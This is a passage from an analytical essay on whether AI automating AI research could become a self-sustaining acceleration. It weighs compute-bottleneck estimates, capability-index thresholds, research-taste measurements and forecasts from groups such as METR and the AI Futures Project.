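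Another reply is that most of the economic estimates of ρ set the ceiling on the speed-up too low. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of what abundant thinking could do, such as testing ideas at smaller scale and stopping bad runs early. But a sceptic who doubts that these measures would achieve so much has no reason to accept his range for ρ.

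One commenter on a forum copy of the Forethought note objects to the starting point instead. For a hypothetical company with today's computers and a single slow researcher, the same formula would imply that unlimited brilliant researchers could work only a few times faster than he does, yet real companies are already far beyond that. The ceiling therefore depends on whether compute or thinking is scarcer at the start, which we can't tell from the formula.

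The effect of better experimental taste also depends on where it enters the formula. If it counts as extra thinking, the ceiling stays at 32 however good the researcher becomes. If it makes each hour of computing more productive, it acts like an increase in K and raises the ceiling in proportion, so a compute multiplier of 2 would raise it to 64. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of taste implies the second reading, under which the ceiling would keep rising as long as the multiplier did.

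### What company budgets reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well thinking replaces compute. They measured the percentage increase in a company's compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Under their assumptions, this percentage is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, thinking can replace compute without limit, but if it is below 1, a lack of compute eventually holds back progress.

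| What researchers combine with their thinking | Estimated σ (standard error) | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 (0.34) | Thinking readily replaces compute |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 (0.18) | Thinking hardly replaces experiments at all |

A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results differ because compute became much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. A unit of compute therefore became cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, while an experiment near the size of the largest models became more expensive.

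Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on which of these results is correct. If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in step with algorithmic efficiency, which adds to E. If σ is below 1, effort reaches a limit, and E falls to the direct elasticity, d. Progress would then accelerate only if discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed human staff could accelerate progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

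The data are too weak to settle the matter. They comprise only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The estimates would not change if the true share were different but constant, but a changing share could badly distort the second estimate, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run.

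Their second model also allows for little improvement in research taste, because it holds constant its factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. An automated researcher that learned to extrapolate better would get more useful experiments from the same chips, even if it always needed them.

### An estimate for today's AI

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for how thinking and compute combine. They rearrange the condition that E exceeds 1 into a product of three quantities, which must also exceed 1:

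- the return to research, which is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort;
- the response of research effort to AI capability;
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

They set the return to research at 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines each AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In Epoch's data, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points. If doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds 4.5 points, that gain has to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. Research effort therefore has to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point.

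To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Even if the reported gain is accurate, it amounts to only about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

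Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a survey, and engineers' labour is only one input to research. But the average may hide a recent rise. If AI had produced none of the fourfold gain over the first eight points and all of it over the last eight, the recent rate would be above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the table shows what some of them would imply if the other figures stayed the same. The percentages are calculated from logarithmic changes, as in the original estimate.

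| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the estimate | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Early training, at small scale | 42% |
| 3-fold | Early training, used in the calculation | 15% |
| 10-fold | The whole training process | 7% |

With the last figure, even a 9% increase per point would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. The first figure, which may be more relevant to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, puts the threshold far out of reach. The calculation therefore suggests that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but it can't rule out that it is.

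The estimate also leaves out a slower loop, in which more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. The condition requires a total of 1. At 9% per point, the research loop supplies 0.56, so the loops through revenue would have to supply the other 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues give the formula for combining the loops but don't estimate the result. If the loops together met the condition, growth could be very fast, but it would depend on buying more computing power as well as saving it.

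### Adding better choice of experiments

In this model, more capable AI helps by getting more research out of each unit of compute spent on thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second channel, in which better taste makes each unit of experimental compute more productive. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before. The multiplier's natural log therefore now rises by ln 2/4.6, or about 0.151, per point.

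The increase applies only to the part of the budget that goes on experiments. If AI directs all of them, research effort rises per ECI point by about

γ × s + 0.151 × x

where s is the share of research spending that goes on AI researchers and x is the share that goes on experiments. The return to researcher quality, γ, measures how much one more ECI point is worth compared with running more copies of the same model. At 0.2, one point is worth about 22% more copies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3, from two older studies of different tasks.

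The total has to exceed 0.154. The table shows the result for three ways of dividing the budget.

| People | AI researchers | Experiments | Total if γ = 0.15 | Total if γ = 0.2 | Total if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.151 | 0.176 | 0.226 |
| None | 10% | 90% | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.166 |
| One third | One third | One third | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.150 |

Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that a fully automated laboratory would meet the condition for almost any division of the budget if γ is above about 0.21, as it is over most of its estimated range. If people still account for a third of the spending, the condition holds only in the upper half of that range, and it fails throughout the range once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Spending on people adds nothing to the total in this calculation because their abilities don't improve with the ECI.

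Taste alone gives 0.151, slightly below the threshold. The margin also depends heavily on the measured rate, whose 95% interval runs from one doubling every 3.1 points to one every 8.8. At the slow end, an automated laboratory that divides its budget equally, with γ at 0.2, reaches only 0.139. As with the trend over time, part of the recent acceleration may reflect how slowly experts improve near their best scores, in which case the true rate is lower.

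The calculation assumes that taste measured on a single chip improves at the same rate as taste in a leading laboratory, where experiments are much larger and many run at once. It also assumes that γ includes none of the benefit of choosing better experiments. Otherwise, the formula counts some of that benefit twice.

### Forecasts and reports from laboratories

The AI Futures Project, whose forecast has taste driving a software-only acceleration, calls one version of this outcome a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes faster than the last because of better taste alone. E falls as rising efficiency makes research harder, and it rises as taste improves. The singularity requires the effect of taste to be larger.

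Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's rate into the project's model. They started from parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, had chosen in August 2026, under which taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Replacing 8 with TasteVal's 4.6 raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from mid-2030 to late 2028.

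These results use the same assumption about larger laboratories. They also assume that the rate of improvement since December 2025 continues, and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The results mainly show that the model is very sensitive to how fast taste improves, and are weaker evidence of how likely a singularity is.

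AI could also become very powerful without superhuman taste. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a deliberately conservative forecast in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The forecast's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, and most of its simulations produce at least a thousandfold gain in AI efficiency by 2035. But it assumes that computing power keeps growing at current rates, so these gains don't depend on self-sustaining acceleration.

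Reports from inside the companies show a large increase in the use of AI but give less evidence of its effect on the overall pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic compared research decisions made by its Mythos Preview model with decisions made by people, and the model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much OpenAI values such work, but compute is an input to research and doesn't measure its results.

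Anthropic also assesses whether AI has dramatically accelerated its progress. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for such an acceleration and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, but it fits the estimate that the loop is still too weak.

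A dramatic acceleration is not necessarily self-sustaining, however. AI could triple the pace of research once but leave E below 1, and progress would then slow from that higher speed. A laboratory could also pass the threshold of E = 1 without noticing. If E were 1.2 and the first doubling took 12 months, the next would be only about seven weeks shorter, a difference that ordinary variation in the pace of research could easily hide.
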